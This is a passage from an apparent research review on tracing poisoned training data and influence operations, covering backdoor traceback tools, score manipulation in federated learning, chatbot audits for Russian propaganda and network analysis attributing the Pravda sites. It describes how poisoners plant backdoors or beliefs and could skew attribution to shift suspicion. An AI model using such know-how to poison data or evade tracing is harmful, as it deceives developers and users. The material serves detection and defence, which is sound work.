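The methods above need records from training, such as gradients or updates. Gao, Quan and colleagues (2026), in *Beware What You Autocomplete*, point out that large-scale developers typically don't keep gradients. Their method, CodeTracer, needs only the fine-tuning files and one insecure suggestion from a code-completion model.

A language model first writes a structured description of the unsafe behaviour. CodeTracer then retrieves the 500 files with the most similar functions, and the language model checks whether each file contains the same behaviour. In the main experiments, the fine-tuning set had 80,000 clean Python files and usually 20 poisoned ones. The researchers tested eight attacks with three kinds of insecure code, such as connecting to a server without checking its certificate.

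CodeTracer missed at most 3% of the poisoned files, while Poison Forensics, an older method, missed between 17% and 89%. Gao and colleagues attribute its failure to disguised code that did not form a separate cluster. When they added clean files, for a total of 8 million, CodeTracer still missed at most 2%. Each trace cost about 33 cents.

The paper gives conflicting results for an attack with 140 poisoned files. The reported accuracy implies that CodeTracer missed all of them, but another table gives a miss rate of 2%. The number of correct decisions equals the number of clean files cleared, so the researchers may have left the poisoned files out of that count.

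CodeTracer also flagged between 25 and 72 clean files in each test. That is less than 0.1% of the clean files, but when there were only 20 poisoned files, more than half of the flagged files were clean. Some of these clean files may contain the same insecure code, written by mistake. CodeTracer looks for matching behaviour and does not measure influence, so it can't distinguish a planted flaw from an accidental one that had no effect on the output.

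Removing the flagged files reduced the attacks' success rate to 3% or less, so those files included the cause, even though many of them were clean. This makes CodeTracer more useful for repairing a model than for accusing anyone.

It also identifies files, not people. The researchers made the poisoned examples by altering real files from GitHub, and a real poisoner could do the same with a copy of someone else's project. The names in such a file might all belong to honest programmers. To find the poisoner, an investigator would need to know which account uploaded the altered version and who controlled that account.

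### Scores that contributors can distort

Developers can also score contributors by how much their data improves a model, for example to decide whom to pay. *On the Fragility of Data Attribution When Learning Is Distributed* (Gao, Hui and colleagues, 2026) tested whether one participant in federated learning could inflate its score without noticeably harming the model. The main score was a federated version of the Shapley value, which averages how much a participant improves the model when it joins different groups of other participants.

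The researchers tested nine combinations of datasets and networks, with ten participants each. In every case, the participant they chose as the manipulator ranked last before the manipulation and between second and seventh after it. The honest participants' scores also changed, and most of these participants lost part of their share.

The model's accuracy fell by 0.7 percentage points on average. The largest drop was 4.4 points, which a developer might notice, but accuracy rose in three cases. A standard filter for unusual updates identified the manipulator at most 2% of the time, compared with 10% for random guessing. Participants that already ranked near the top gained little or nothing.

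These scores measure general usefulness, not responsibility for a particular bad output, so the study doesn't show that someone could fool UTrace the same way. A poisoner would also want a lower traceback score, not a higher one. But some of the underlying measurements are similar, including the leave-one-out test, where the researchers found the same kind of inflation. The results also show that one participant can change how others rank. If traceback scores had the same weakness, a poisoner might be able to shift suspicion onto someone else.

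A high contribution score is therefore poor evidence that a supplier is innocent, because a supplier could provide data that improves a model's accuracy and still plant a backdoor in the model.

### From ten owners to the web

For a web corpus, traceback would need an observed bad output, suitable records from training, and reliable labels that show who contributed what. The methods differ in what they need and what they identify.

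| Method | Main records needed | What it identifies |
|---|---|---|
| Poison Forensics | Training data and the model | Training items |
| GAS | Training data and checkpoints | Training items |
| UTrace | Checkpoints, compressed gradients and owner labels | Data owners |
| Federated traceback | Checkpoints and participants' updates | Participants |
| CodeTracer | Fine-tuning files | Files |

The first requirement rules out any backdoor that nobody has triggered. Using GAS to look for targets could help, but only if the developer tests the right input. The reports must also be honest. Rose and colleagues warn that someone could submit a false report to incriminate a data owner, and Gao, Quan and colleagues suggest having a person review reports before an investigation begins.

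Storing gradients for a web corpus may be easier than calculating them. At UTrace's settings for CIFAR-10, each item needs 64 numbers at each of 50 checkpoints. For Olmo 3's 9.7 billion web documents, that would be about 124 terabytes at four bytes per number, which a large developer could store. But the developer would also have to run the whole corpus through the model 50 more times, which would take many times the compute used for training. Using fewer checkpoints would reduce the work, but might miss the stage when the model learned the planted behaviour.

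CodeTracer avoids this drawback, but insecure code is easier to recognise than a planted belief. If a chatbot says that the dam is safe, a search for pages with the same claim would also find posts by sincere engineers and reprinted agency reports. The answer gives little indication of which page the model learned the claim from, unless it repeats a page word for word, a clue covered in the next section.

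Even with complete records, fake accounts would make contributor labels a problem. Owners in the CIFAR-10 tests averaged about 5,000 pictures each, but a poisoner who spreads 250 documents over 250 domains leaves only one on each, so no domain would have a group of high scores to average.

Large honest sites have the opposite problem, because more pages mean more chances for an extreme score. If scores for honest pages follow a bell curve, the highest score will typically be about three standard deviations above the mean on a site with 1,000 pages, and about five above on a site with 10 million. UTrace's averages would therefore need an adjustment for site size before anyone could compare a blogging platform with a small news site.

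False accusations would multiply too. At an error rate of 0.1%, a single test of 10 million innocent websites would produce 10,000 of them.

### Why two poisoners mean two investigations

Traceback works on one output at a time. Suppose one party, North, plants the claim that a dam is safe, and another, South, plants the claim that it will be cheap. If a user reports a false answer about safety, the trace should lead to North's pages, since South's did little to cause it. South would come under suspicion only after someone reported a false answer about cost. The investigator would then have two lists of suspects and no evidence linking them.

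Investigators can't infer the number of parties from the number of investigations, though. There would still be two investigations if North had planted both claims, and only one if both firms had planted the safety claim.

Gao, Quan and colleagues tried to separate four poisoning attacks planted in one dataset, only one of which was set up to cause the insecure suggestion. CodeTracer missed at most 2% of the responsible files, with a false alarm rate of 0.00. That rate is too coarse to show that CodeTracer ignored the other three attacks. If each attack had the usual 20 files, flagging all 60 unrelated ones would add only 0.00075 to the false alarm rate, which rounds to 0.00. The four attacks also planted the same kind of insecure code, so a search for that behaviour could easily find them all.

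To link two investigations, the investigator could first look for contributors who appear in both. If the same account supplied the pages behind the safety claim and the cost claim, one party may be responsible for both. The investigator should also trace a few ordinary mistakes for comparison, because a very large site might rank highly for almost any output.

Influence scores alone can't show whether North and South worked together. If the lists have no contributor in common, investigators have to link the two firms through the kinds of evidence described earlier, such as an unusual phrase on both sets of pages, shared hosting records or messages between the firms.

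## Audits of web archives and chatbot answers

Traceback needs training records that developers rarely share. Outsiders can instead search public web archives for pages from a suspected campaign, or question trained models and check whether the campaign's text or claims appear in their answers. Think tanks, journalists and academics have done both, mostly to study Russian and Chinese influence operations.

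### Four operations in one archive

The most direct check of an archive is *Pravda in the pipeline*, published in April 2026 by the Atlantic Council's Digital Forensic Research Lab (DFRLab). The researchers searched Common Crawl for material from four known operations: Pravda, a network of sites that republish pro-Kremlin material; RT, a Russian state broadcaster; RRN (Reliable Russian News, later Reliable Recent News), a site in the Russian campaign Doppelgänger; and Glassbridge, Google's name for a group of Chinese public relations firms that distribute state media under other labels.

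DFRLab searched Common Crawl's index for the domains of the operations' sites. This is quick and precise, but it finds only sites an analyst already knows to look for.

DFRLab ran the completion test on Llama 3.1 405B Base, a large model from Meta. A base model has not been trained to act as an assistant, so it continues the text it receives. The researchers entered the opening sentence of an article and checked whether the model produced the rest. A long match is strong evidence that the model was trained on that text. Even a model with a 50% chance of guessing each next word correctly would get 50 in a row right only about once in a quadrillion attempts.

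| Operation | Found in Common Crawl | Result of the completion test |
|---|---|---|
| Pravda, English-language site | 37 articles in November 2024, about 40,000 a year later | No fair test possible, as most articles are newer than the model |
| RT | One article from January 2023, with at least 17 captures that year | Almost word for word |
| RRN | Nearly 10,000 pages from 2023 | No match |
| Glassbridge, news pages | Pages without any article text | No match |
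| Glassbridge, press releases | Full text | Almost word for word in one case |

The number of archived pages depends on the crawler's behaviour as well as the publisher's, so Pravda's thousandfold growth in the archive doesn't mean that the network published a thousand times more. The English-language site had been adding articles since 2023, but Common Crawl began saving them in large numbers only in November 2024. DFRLab suspects that the crawler had started to rank the site higher, which can happen when other sites link to it. DFRLab's *Russia-linked Pravda network cited on Wikipedia, LLMs, and X* (2025) had already documented links to the network in Wikipedia articles, but nobody has shown that they caused the change. The site also gives crawlers a full list of its pages, as many ordinary sites do.

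A developer would discard most of these pages. If its filters kept the same share as Olmo 3's did, just under 4%, about 1,500 of the 40,000 would reach the model. DFRLab expects the pages to skew future models on subjects that matter to Russian foreign policy, but it could not test this. It also cites the finding that 250 documents can compromise a model, but that finding concerned backdoors, not political claims.

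### What a completed article proves

The RT article promoted a false story about US-Ukrainian biological weapons laboratories. DFRLab thinks the model could recite it because Common Crawl had captured it 17 times. Models memorise repeated text more readily, but Meta removes duplicates before training, so those captures may have counted as far fewer. Copies on other websites may have mattered just as much. The match shows that the model learned the article, but it doesn't identify the web address the text came from.

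The model's failure to reproduce RRN pages is harder to interpret. DFRLab takes it as a sign that material can be in the archive without reaching the model. That is possible, since Meta filters its data, but a model can also learn from a text without being able to recite it, so the RRN pages may have been in the training data even though this test did not detect them.

Glassbridge's news pages probably could not have influenced the model. They load their articles with JavaScript, code that runs in the reader's browser, and Common Crawl saves pages without running it. DFRLab checked several of the saved pages and found no article text in any of them. A domain search alone would have counted these pages as contamination.

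The same domains also carry paid press releases as ordinary text. One, from the Chinese state broadcaster CGTN, advertised a documentary about the Iraq War, and the model reproduced it almost word for word. The model also gave the correct phone number and web address for a company whose announcement had appeared on Glassbridge sites. But CGTN's release was also on PR Newswire, a commercial service that sends press releases to many outlets, so the model may have learned it from a source other than Glassbridge sites.

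DFRLab chose Llama because few base models of that size are public. Its training data ends in December 2023, and DFRLab describes it as about two generations behind the leading models. The audit also gives no success rate for ordinary news articles of the same age, so it's impossible to say whether the model memorised propaganda more or less readily than anything else.

### Repeating a claim and citing a site

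Audits of chatbots count either the answers that repeat a false claim or the answers that cite a suspect site, and the two counts can differ widely. The best-known figure comes from *A well-funded Moscow-based global ‘news’ network has infected Western artificial intelligence tools* (2025), by NewsGuard, a company that rates news sites. It tested ten chatbots on 15 false claims that the Pravda network had spread. Analysts asked about each claim with a neutral question, a question that assumed the claim was true, and a request designed to produce misinformation. Of the 450 answers, 33.55% repeated the claim, 48.22% debunked it and 18.22% did neither.

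The first of these percentages corresponds to 151 answers. Only 56 of the 450 answers linked to a false Pravda story, so at least 95 of the 151 repeated a claim without citing the network. Some of these came from the two chatbots that never cite sources. In other cases, the claim may have come from a different site, from training data, or from the question itself.

Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs grooming or data voids?*, found the opposite pattern. In April 2025 they put 13 questions to ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Grok from Manchester and Bern, using four separate sessions of each chatbot in each city. Of the 416 answers, 21 (5%) supported a false claim and 34 (8%) cited a Pravda site. Only four of those 34 used a Pravda link to support the false claim. Of the other 30, about a third presented the Pravda sites as one side of "conflicting reports", and only one explicitly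 warned that a Pravda site was a source of disinformation.

Pravda is also only one of many possible sources. For *Talking points*, an Institute for Strategic Dialogue investigation, Maristany de las Casas (2025) asked four chatbots 15 questions about the war in Ukraine in each of five languages. He counted citations of any source attributed to the Russian state, including state media, sites tied to intelligence agencies and covert operations. Of the 300 answers, 18% cited such sources, but only two links led to Pravda.

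The German broadcaster NDR found a similarly low figure in 2026, when chatbots cited Pravda in two of its 30 queries, according to the Czech portal Centrum.cz. NDR data journalist Katharina Bews examined the network's German-language site and concluded that it was aimed mainly at chatbots. The site had published over 800,000 articles in three years, or about 730 a day, although the average in June 2026 was 100.

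### Two audits of obscure claims

Researchers at the British think tank Demos focused on one source, the Foundation to Battle Injustice. It presents itself as a human rights group, but its founder was Yevgeny Prigozhin, the late head of the Wagner mercenary force, and the US and the EU have sanctioned it. The title of Miller, Perry and Devine's *GEO for Geopolitics* refers to generative engine optimisation, the business of making web pages more visible to chatbots.

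*AI chatbots citing Russian propaganda sourced from EU-sanctioned outlet* (Nilsson-Julien, 2026) reports that the Demos team took 50 claims from ten of the foundation's articles and wrote questions in English, French and German for models from OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, xAI and Mistral. In 16.6% of the answers, the model endorsed a claim, repeated it uncritically or treated it as a legitimate part of the debate. Another 30.9% discussed the subject without mentioning that the source was under sanctions, and 52% rejected or debunked the claim in some way. *AI Manipulation* (Miller, 2026) reports that there were 3,000 answers in total, containing 437 different links to the operation's content across many sites.

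The highest repetition rates come from the Global Disinformation Index's *Russia benefitting from Data Voids to influence LLMs* (2026). The organization, which tracks disinformation sites, commissioned a test of Claude Sonnet 5 and Mistral Large on subjects that Kremlin-aligned sites promote and mainstream media hardly cover. Each model gave 128 answers about contested or false claims. Claude repeated the claim in 70% of its answers and Mistral in 71%.

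One question was whether Russia had taken the Ukrainian village of Volnoye. Mistral answered it eight times. Some answers stated the capture as fact, some attributed the claim to the Russian defence ministry, with or without a warning, and some reported no evidence for it. An auditor who asked only once could have recorded any of these results.

### Why the rates range from 5% to 71%

These figures measure different things, so they can't show whether chatbots have become more or less vulnerable since 2025.

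| Audit | Answers | What the auditors counted | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| NewsGuard | 450 | Repeating the claim, even with a caution | 33.6% |
| Alyukov and colleagues | 416 | Confirming the claim | 5% |
| Alyukov and colleagues | 416 | Citing Pravda | 8% |
| Maristany de las Casas | 300 | Citing any Russian state-attributed source | 18% |
| Miller and colleagues | 3,000 | Serving the foundation's aims | 16.6% |
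| GDI | 256 | Repeating the claim in any form | About 70% |
| NDR | 30 | Citing Pravda | 6.7% |

The scoring rules explain part of the gap. GDI counted an answer as a repeat even if it named the Russian source and warned that nobody had confirmed the report. Among the answers that repeated the claim, Claude flagged or contradicted it in 60% and presented it as true in 28%. Mistral flagged or contradicted it in 20% and presented it as true in 48%. Answers that presented the claim as true made up about 20% of all 128 answers for Claude and 34% for Mistral, far below the headline figure.

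NewsGuard also counts an answer as misinformation if it repeats a false claim with only a disclaimer. An earlier NewsGuard audit, from 2024, reported these answers separately. According to the Business and Human Rights Resource Centre, 152 of that audit's 570 answers stated the false claim outright and 29 repeated it with a disclaimer. The share of answers repeating false claims was therefore 31.75%, or 26.7% if those with disclaimers are excluded.

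The wording of a question also affects the answer. Maristany de las Casas found Russian state-attributed sources in 11% of answers to neutral questions, 18% of answers to suggestive ones and 24% of answers to questions that demanded support for a fixed opinion. NewsGuard's question "Why did Zelensky ban Truth Social?" falsely assumes that the Ukrainian president banned Donald Trump's social network, and six of the ten chatbots accepted the premise. Alyukov and colleagues asked instead whether he had banned it, and no chatbot cited Pravda (appendix, *References to Pravda domains by prompt type*, 2025).

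Results also depend on the product. Alyukov and colleagues collected 416 answers, of which 21 supported false claims. Gemini gave 14 of those 21, while Copilot's answers contained almost all the Pravda links. Demos tested several models through developer interfaces. OpenAI told Nilsson-Julien that the model in question had been retired and had never been part of the public ChatGPT, and Mistral said that its consumer product has safeguards missing from the raw model.

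An audit can change what later audits find. After NewsGuard published its list of false claims, a chatbot searching the web could find debunkings of them. In an informal retest of two of NewsGuard's questions, described in a November 2025 comment from the University of Technology Sydney, ChatGPT and Copilot dismissed both claims and linked to fact-checkers (UTS, 2025).

### Estimating how many people see such answers

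None of these audits used a representative sample of what people ask. American Sunlight Project's *How many LLM users are exposed to Russian propaganda?* tries to estimate real exposure in the European Union. The American Sunlight Project is the US nonprofit that coined the term "LLM grooming". Its calculation has four steps:

1. Multiply each country's population by the share of people who use chatbots for news, to get a monthly number of visits.
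2. Multiply this by Ukraine's estimated share of Google searches.
3. Multiply by the average number of questions per chatbot visit.
4. Multiply by 18%, the share of answers with Russian state-attributed sources in the audit by Maristany de las Casas.

The result is 504,060 "Russian-influenced" answers a month. The American Sunlight Project calls this a conservative baseline, mainly because it assumes that people who use chatbots for news do so only once a month.

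However, the 18% may make the estimate too high, because two-thirds of the questions behind it were biased or malicious, and real users may mostly ask neutral ones. Using the 11% for neutral questions lowers the total to about 308,000. An answer that cites RT may also criticise it, so a citation doesn't necessarily show influence. Almost none of the citations behind the 18% led to Pravda, the network that prompted the idea of grooming, so the estimate provides very little information about that network.

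### Data voids or deliberate grooming

A data void is a subject on which reliable sources have published little or nothing. A chatbot that searches the web for such a subject will find whatever exists, even propaganda. Alyukov and colleagues argue that data voids explain most of the Pravda citations in their audit better than grooming does.

They reason that if grooming had worked, Pravda links should have appeared across all kinds of question, but the citations were unevenly distributed. Three of the 13 questions concerned well-known false claims that major media had debunked, and none of the 96 answers to them cited Pravda. NewsGuard's five narrow questions drew 14 citations, and the other five questions, which closely followed obscure stories on Pravda sites, drew 20.

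They also criticise NewsGuard for not publishing all its prompts, for using obscure prompts meant to get around safety filters, and for treating answers that flagged a claim as if they had repeated it. The last criticism is only partly right. Under NewsGuard's published rules, an answer that flags a claim counts as a debunk if it classifies the claim as misinformation, and as a repeat if it only urges caution.

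The distribution of citations doesn't separate the two explanations clearly enough for the argument. A successful groomer would also have most effect where honest pages are scarce, just as planted associations in the theory of several groups work best where ordinary data does little to counter them. Alyukov and colleagues acknowledge that a campaign could target data voids, but they doubt that Pravda does, because it translates pro-Kremlin material in bulk, whether or not Western media have covered the subject. However, a publisher that floods every subject will fill the voids even without targeting them.

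A false claim can create its own void. GDI points out that no mainstream outlet reported the capture of Volnoye because it had not happened. Thomas Germain's hot-dog ranking also worked because nobody else had written about the contest he made up. News coverage of his experiment then filled the void. A reader's comment below Schneier (2026), *Poisoning AI Training Data*, quotes Grok describing Germain's article as a deliberate fake.

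A data void therefore explains why a chatbot picked a bad page, while grooming explains why someone published it. Lawfare, a website on law and national security, likewise attributes some failures to false stories that spread until chatbots found them and others to deliberate attempts at corruption. In an earlier commentary, *‘Data Voids’ Cause AI Models to Spread Russian Disinformation*, NewsGuard's own co-chief executive, Crovitz, had blamed a lack of better sources.

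The evidence of intent in these audits is mostly indirect. NewsGuard notes that one English-language Pravda site averaged only 955 visitors a month, which suggests that the network was not written for people. But a failed propaganda site would also have low traffic. Alyukov and colleagues add that Kremlin campaigns often exaggerate their influence to justify their budgets, so a contractor might publish in bulk just to report large numbers.

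Miller points to the design of the foundation's web pages, 98% of which allowed AI crawlers to extract unlimited text. flyingpenguin's *Haversack of RAG*, a polemical blog post about the Demos report, objects that a common website plugin applies this setting automatically, and that Demos's own announcement page has it too. If so, the setting is not evidence of a plan. The post's other main objection is that Demos never checked whether the claims came from web retrieval or from the models' training. The links in the answers suggest retrieval, but asking the same questions with web search switched off would have tested this more directly. The post also argues that the method may be flawed because a NewsGuard test on Australian elections produced the same figure, 16.6%. This argument is less convincing, since two audits can easily produce the same number by chance.

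### Which of the five questions the audits answer

DFRLab's domain search shows whether an archive is contaminated, and its completion test shows whether one model's training data is. Most of the chatbot audits show that a claim can reach users, but not whether the training data contained it, because the chatbots could search the web.

The audits by Demos and NDR also help with grouping. Demos followed the foundation's material across 437 links, and Bews found that 80% of the German Pravda site's sources were channels on the messaging service Telegram. But both sets of investigators started from a known organisation or network rather than discovering the group from unlabelled pages.

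None of the audits establishes coordination, and the names of operators and sponsors came from earlier investigations. For example, the French agency Viginum had already linked Pravda to a company in Crimea. DFRLab found four operations in Common Crawl, but it knew their names before it searched and had no way to notice a fifth. Its search therefore doesn't establish how many parties were involved.

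A repeated claim is weaker evidence still, because a chatbot could have picked it up from many sources. RT and Pravda have both spread the story about biological laboratories, but they are not independent sources. Pravda republishes sanctioned Russian media and Telegram channels, according to DFRLab's *Sanctioned Kremlin-affiliated content persists via Pravda Network* (2026). A chatbot that repeats the story may have got it from either of them, or from any site that copied one.

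A chatbot's link may lead to a third party rather than the original publisher. In the audit by Maristany de las Casas, ChatGPT used the same RT article to support answers in three languages, but linked to an Azerbaijani site that had reposted it. GDI also found that Claude sometimes searched the web without citing sources, so the auditors had to infer its sources from the answers.

GDI then tested Claude with and without an exclusion list of 191 known sites. At least one of these sites appeared in Claude's search results for 30 of 34 comparable answers without the list, and for one with it. The number of answers that agreed with the false claim hardly changed, at 10 in one condition and 13 in the other, though GDI cautions that the sample is too small to show a difference. If larger tests confirm this, the claims must also be reaching Claude by other routes, and it would be a mistake to blame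 the sites it usually cites.

A claim in a chatbot's answer can come from the user's question, fabrication by the model, or the developer, without any outside party having planted it. Centrum.cz describes a test by the researcher Ihor Samokhodskyi, who asked several chatbots seven questions about Russian disinformation. Alice, a chatbot from the Russian company Yandex, supported Kremlin propaganda in 86% of its answers in Russian and refused to answer 86% of the same questions in English. In one case it produced a truthful answer about the massacre in Bucha and then replaced it with a refusal. An auditor who saw only the final answers could not tell poisoned data from censorship by the developer.

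Exact wording helps identify a source more than a claim does. When Llama reproduced CGTN's press release word for word, the text pointed to CGTN, which a general criticism of the Iraq War would not have done. But the wording could not show whether the crawler had found the release on a Glassbridge site or elsewhere, so an investigator who wants to know who runs the sites has to examine the sites themselves.

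## Grouping websites and documents by common operator

Investigators who suspect that one party runs many websites look for features that those sites share and unrelated sites usually don't. The method comes mainly from research on social media, where researchers can check their results against the lists platforms have published of accounts that took part in known operations.

### From shared traces to clusters

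Pacheco, Hui and colleagues (2020), in *Uncovering Coordinated Networks on Social Media*, describe a general procedure for finding coordinated accounts. Adapted to websites, it has five steps:

1. Choose the traces, meaning anything a common operator might leave on several sites. Examples are near-identical articles, matching publication times, the same outgoing links, page templates, registration dates and servers, and shared tracking codes (the account numbers that sites put in their pages to collect visitor statistics or advertising income).
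2. Measure how similar each pair of sites is, giving rare items more weight. Two sites that link to the same obscure Telegram channel have more in common than two that link to the BBC.
3. Find out how similar unrelated sites of the same size and subject are.
4. Link the pairs whose similarity exceeds that level.
5. Look for clusters in the resulting network. In the simplest version, two sites are in the same cluster if any chain of links connects them.

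The traces may need cleaning first. *Israel-Hamas War on X*, a 2026 application of this procedure, strips tracking information from web addresses and merges near-identical images, because a cropped copy would otherwise count as a different image.

The last step is sensitive to mistakes. If North and South each run 100 sites, there are 10,000 pairs with one site from each firm. A single false link between them makes all 200 sites look like one network. Even if each pair has only a 1 in 10,000 chance of being similar by coincidence, the probability of at least one false link is 63%.

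### Measuring shared text

Jaccard similarity is the number of items two sets share, divided by the number of distinct items in the two sets combined. To apply it to texts, an analyst splits each text into short runs of words. "The dam is safe" contains the word pairs "the dam", "dam is" and "is safe", while "the dam is cheap" contains "the dam", "dam is" and "is cheap". The texts share two of four distinct pairs, so their similarity is 2/4, or 0.5.

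MinHash estimates this figure without comparing the full sets. It gives every word pair a random number and keeps only the lowest in each text. It then repeats this with new numbers and counts how often the two texts' lowest numbers match.

| Word pair | Found in | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| the dam | Both texts | 7 | 2 | 9 | 5 |
| dam is | Both texts | 3 | 8 | 6 | 4 |
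| is safe | First text | 5 | 6 | 1 | 8 |
| is cheap | Second text | 9 | 4 | 7 | 1 |
| Lowest number in the first text | | 3 | 2 | 1 | 4 |
| Lowest number in the second text | | 3 | 2 | 6 | 1 |

The lowest numbers match in two of four rounds, so the estimated similarity is 0.5. This works because each of the four pairs is equally likely to get the lowest number across both texts, and their lowest numbers match only when both texts contain that pair. The typical error is √(J(1 − J)/k), where J is the true similarity and k is the number of rounds. For these texts, the error is 0.25 with four rounds and about 0.04 with 128.

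Checking every pair of Olmo 3's 9.7 billion web documents would take about 47 quintillion comparisons. MinHash avoids most of them by sorting documents by their lowest hash values and comparing only those that share several.

The same ratio works for other traces. Pacheco and colleagues used it to compare the images that 2,945 Twitter accounts had posted about the Hong Kong protests. They kept the strongest 1% of links and found 315 accounts in three clusters, one supporting the protests and two opposing them.

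However, translation removes shared wording. *Detecting Synthetic Political Narratives in Cross-Platform Social Media Discourse* (2026) scored Telegram channels for signs of synthetic narratives. Rybar, a Russian-language channel, ranked last among them for every event, partly because its phrases hardly overlapped with those of English-language channels. A French article and its German translation would likewise look unrelated, so an analyst needs traces that translation doesn't change, such as links and images.

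### How much similarity to expect by chance

Busy accounts overlap more than quiet ones even if they have nothing to do with each other. Silva, Pote and colleagues (2026), in *A null model to detect coordinated online behavior*, correct for this by calculating how similar two accounts would be if they chose items at random. They keep each account's number of posts and each item's overall popularity, but shuffle who posted what. After 100,000 random draws, they calculate

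p = (1 + β)/(1 + 100,000),

where β is the number of draws in which the similarity was at least as high as the real one. A small p means that chance would rarely produce such a strong match.

In data from a Cuban operation, two pairs of accounts each had a hashtag similarity of about 0.74, so a fixed threshold would have treated both pairs alike. But p was below 0.01 for the less active pair and above 0.9 for the more active pair, whose similarity was lower than chance would usually produce.

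The shuffle doesn't account for every innocent cause of similarity. Pacheco and colleagues warn that share buttons on news sites produce identical messages from people who have never met. Their largest cluster for one day in October 2018 contained 404 accounts whose posts were alike because they came through the same app, which sent messages to Donald Trump about gun deaths.

For news outlets, shared timing is weaker evidence of a common operator than shared wording. *Coordinated Information Dissemination on Telegram During Political Turbulence* (Antonakaki and Ioannidis, 2026) examines how global news channels covered Venezuela. Attention rose sharply in early January 2026, but the study detected no near-duplicate text at that time. Near-identical articles on supposedly independent sites would therefore be more suspicious than a simultaneous burst of coverage, unless the sites subscribe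 to the same news agency.

### Tests against known operations

Pacheco and colleagues checked their clusters by hand because they had no list of known operations to compare them with. *Unmasking the Web of Deceit* (Luceri, Pantè and colleagues, 2023) used accounts that Twitter had attributed to operations from six countries or groups of countries. For comparison, it added ordinary accounts that had discussed the same subjects at the same time.

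Thresholds from earlier research did little better than guessing, with average AUROCs between 0.47 and 0.61 on five traces (guessing would score 0.5). Choosing the best threshold for each trace raised the range only to 0.52–0.72.

One reason is that no single trace covered every operation. The table shows the share of operation accounts that each trace captured in four of the six cases.

| Trace | China | Cuba | Iran | Russia |
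|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rapid retweets | 12% | 71% | 22% | 34% |
| Same retweets | 58% | 94% | 62% | 59% |
| Same links | 77% | 44% | 61% | 94% |
| Same hashtag sequences | 17% | 82% | 25% | 60% |
| Similar text | 32% | 73% | 64% | 90% |
| Any of the five | 84% | 97% | 87% | 97% |

Luceri and colleagues therefore linked two accounts if they matched on any trace. They ranked the accounts by eigenvector centrality, which is high for accounts with many links to well-connected accounts. This raised the average AUROC to 0.83. A classifier trained on labelled accounts reached 0.94, and 96% of the accounts it flagged belonged to an operation.

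They don't report a false-positive rate, but it can be estimated from their test on all the countries together, where the classifier had a precision of 0.95 and found 70% of the operation accounts. About 6% of the accounts in the full dataset belonged to operations. If the test had the same mix, the classifier wrongly flagged about 0.2% of ordinary accounts. With that error rate, only about a quarter of the accounts it flagged would be operation accounts in a population where one account in 1,000 belonged to an operation.

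The comparison may also have been too easy. Luceri and colleagues collected at most 100 tweets from each ordinary account. The Chinese operation's accounts averaged about 2,700 tweets each, compared with 46 for the ordinary accounts in that comparison. Accounts with more tweets have more chances to match others, so the method may partly have measured how much each account tweeted.

Silva and colleagues, who correct for activity, report a lower average AUROC of about 0.75 for their best method. They tested nine operations separately, and scores ranged from 1.0 for a Venezuelan operation to 0.34 for an Iranian one, where ordinary accounts looked more coordinated than the operation's. Only about half of the operations' accounts had posted enough to be scored. An earlier study, *On the Detection of Disinformation Campaign Activity with Network Analysis* (2020), also found that accuracy fell for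 operations missing from the training data and for legitimate communities.

Tests on datasets that contain several operations show more about how well operations can be detected than about how well they can be counted. When Luceri and colleagues combined all six cases, the accounts formed visible clusters by country. But the classifier only separated operation accounts from ordinary ones, and the researchers had already merged different campaigns from the same country.

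Pacheco and colleagues found separate clusters when they combined retweets and links in data about the White Helmets, a Syrian rescue group. They took this as a sign of independent campaigns. However, Luceri and colleagues found that different traces often captured different accounts within the same operation. Separate clusters may therefore belong to one party that uses some accounts to retweet and others to post links.

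### From accounts to websites

*Tracking the Takes and Trajectories of English-Language News Narratives* (2025) applied a related method to websites. It used NETINF, an algorithm that uses the order of publication to infer which sites pass stories to which others. The analysis covered 40,325 stories spread mainly by unreliable or mixed-reliability sites.

One cluster contained 338 seemingly local news sites, all owned and operated by Metric Media. The largest cluster contained 885 fairly mainstream and tabloid sites, whose top stories were about the Kardashians. The algorithm formed each cluster because stories spread among its sites, and only ownership information showed that the first had a single operator.

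*Network Information Enhances Unreliable News Domain Detection* (2026) connects news sites if the same Telegram chats share them, and uses these connections to predict the sites' reliability. The connections don't establish a common operator, because sites with different owners can have the same readers.

Campaigns that use generated text are harder to study because researchers seldom know who belongs to them. *TeleTwin* (2026) simulates Telegram discussions during a crisis, and researchers insert campaigns run with language models into the simulation. They know which accounts they inserted, so they can count a detector's mistakes exactly, but a simulated campaign may behave differently from a real one.

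### How Viginum linked the Pravda sites

The French agency Viginum combined these traces to investigate the Pravda network. Between September and December 2023, it expanded its investigation from one site, pravda-fr.com, to 193 (*Portal Kombat*, 2024).

Viginum first found four sister sites aimed at Germany, Poland, Spain and English-speaking countries. All five sites used the same server in Russia, the same page structure and design, and the same external links. Four of the five were registered on the same day in June 2023.

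The first five sites had a similar design to some that Viginum had already found, which targeted Russian speakers in Ukraine. The investigators searched for a distinctive string in the pages' source code and identified 41 such sites, most of them named after a city. These had the same favicon, the small icon in a browser tab, as the first five, and their servers had neighbouring addresses. Viginum tested the 255 possible addresses in that range and found the one that hosted pravda-fr.com. It concluded from this evidence, with high confidence, that both groups of sites belonged to one infrastructure.

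Server addresses then led to 147 older sites for towns and regions in Russia and Ukraine, created from 2013 onwards. Registration records showed that sites were registered in large batches, including 30 within a few minutes on 29 November 2018. Unrelated local publishers would be very unlikely to register their sites so close together, even if they chose the same design.

The servers were on the network of Reg.ru, a Russian registrar and hosting provider, so sharing that network is only weak evidence of a common operator. A shared address within the network is stronger evidence, and a shared address together with the same favicon and page structure is stronger still.

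DFRLab's *Russia’s so-called “Pravda” network expands worldwide* (2025), written with the Finnish company CheckFirst, also reports that the older sites and the newer Pravda sites fetched their articles through an identical internal interface, with the same address and parameters. This interface is much more distinctive than the design of one older site, which used ColorMag, a theme anyone can install.

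### Who runs the network

In the second part of its report, Viginum named TigerWeb, a web development company in Crimea, and its head, Yevgeny Shevchenko. The next table combines Viginum's evidence with DFRLab's and adds another possible explanation for each clue.

| Clue | Found by | What it suggests | Another possible explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| TigerWeb's logo in archived pages, beside the words "development and technical support" | Viginum | TigerWeb built and maintained the sites | It did so for a client |
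| Shevchenko's email address in older pages | Viginum | He was the contact for the sites | He handled only technical questions |
| Same advertising code on TigerWeb's site and 14 news sites | DFRLab | One account received the advertising income | The developer reused its code on clients' sites |
| Same server address as an early news site in 2015 | DFRLab | Common management | Ordinary shared hosting |

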